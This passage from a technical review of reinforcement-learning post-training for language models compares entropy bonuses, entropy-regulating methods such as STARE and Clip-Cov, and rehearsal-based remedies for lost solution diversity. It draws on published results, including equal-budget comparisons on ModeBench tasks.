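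| Task | Different correct solutions per problem | Effect of the entropy bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 (a version with fewer solutions) | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The entropy bonus helped on problems with many solutions and hurt on problems with few. In mathematics, penalizing entropy worked better. Gai and colleagues explain that extra randomness reduces accuracy, which is worthwhile only if there are enough alternative solutions to find. Four tasks are too few to establish this as a rule, especially since they differ in other ways.

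Good results don't require high entropy either. Li and colleagues' distribution matching had lower entropy than GRPO but produced better solutions. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a run with 17 times the entropy of an ordinary one was hardly more accurate.

Attempts to raise entropy can also go too far. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much extra weight the rare tokens in above-average answers would need to stop entropy from falling. Suppose a batch of updates lowers entropy by 1 unit overall, even though those rare tokens raise it by 5 units. Multiplying their weight by 1.2 cancels the fall, while multiplying it by 1.4 produces an overall rise of 1 unit. The model then samples more rare tokens, which raises entropy further in the next batch. A small change in weight can therefore make the model's output increasingly random instead of increasingly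 certain.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes how entropy changed across successive versions of a search agent. It first collapsed, and the next two versions fell into what Verma calls an "entropy-explosion trap". Raising the clip limit alone did not solve the problem in the fourth version. With Clip-Cov in the fifth, entropy still swung up and down, but less widely.

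Runaway randomness resembles the failure trap, in which an organization drops each new method before practising it enough. A policy that spreads its attempts too widely also gets little successful practice with any one method. But the organization switches methods out of disappointment, whereas the policy becomes too random because its incentive for randomness is too strong.

Luo and colleagues deal with this danger by giving rare tokens more weight only when average entropy is below a target, then returning to ordinary GRPO once it recovers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models this way for over 5,000 steps, and 14- and 32-billion-parameter models for over 1,500, while entropy stayed near the target. Accuracy on two years of AIME problems was 4% to 8% higher than with DAPO and other methods.

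This is some of the best evidence that a remedy can last through long training, but it concerns entropy and accuracy, not the number of solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues did count solutions, and they ran their main trials of rehearsal for 3,072 updates. In the 7-billion-parameter MathIR run, the model trained with rehearsal reached its best level by about update 1,344 and stayed within a point of it until the end, while the model trained without it stopped solving anything.

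### Comparisons on equal budgets

A remedy can look good simply because it uses more computing power. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore gave Dr. GRPO 50% more fresh rollouts than Re:Dr, first by training longer and then by using larger groups. The table shows averages over the five ModeBench tasks for the smallest model.

| Training | Fresh rollouts | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Standard | 44.4% | 0.004 |
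| Dr. GRPO, 12 passes instead of 8 | 50% more | 43.4% | 0.013 |
| Dr. GRPO, groups of 24 instead of 16 | 50% more | 43.5% | 0.008 |
| Re:Dr | Standard | 74.8% | 0.376 |

The extra rollouts barely helped because, by the end of training, the model hardly ever produced the rare solutions. Larger groups would have helped if those solutions had been only slightly too rare to appear in groups of 16.

They also compared Re:Max with other remedies using the same model and the same number of fresh rollouts. GAPO gives right answers more weight when few others in the group use the same solution. SetPO rewards each answer for how much it adds to the variety of meanings in the group. Compared with Dr. GRPO, Re:Max raised PCMD by an average of 0.32, GAPO by 0.23 and SetPO by 0.07. The average rise was no more than 0.02 with UCPO, which evens out the weight given to the right answers in a group, or with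 Semantic-MaxEnt, a bonus for solutions the model has rarely found.

The best method varied by task. GAPO did best in PantryPlan, where it raised PCMD by 0.65, and SetPO raised pass@8 in the Python task from 33.8% to 83.4%. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune these rival methods for ModeBench, so some might do better with other settings.

In the ModeBench trial, the runs with KL penalties also used the same number of rollouts and updates as the runs with rehearsal, and Sinha and colleagues gave inverse scaling, GRPO and FlowRL equal sampling budgets on HypoSpace. Gai and colleagues trained each mathematics model until its reward stopped rising, so their runs may have differed in length. None of these trials compared KL-Cov, inverse scaling, differential smoothing and rehearsal on the same model and tasks.
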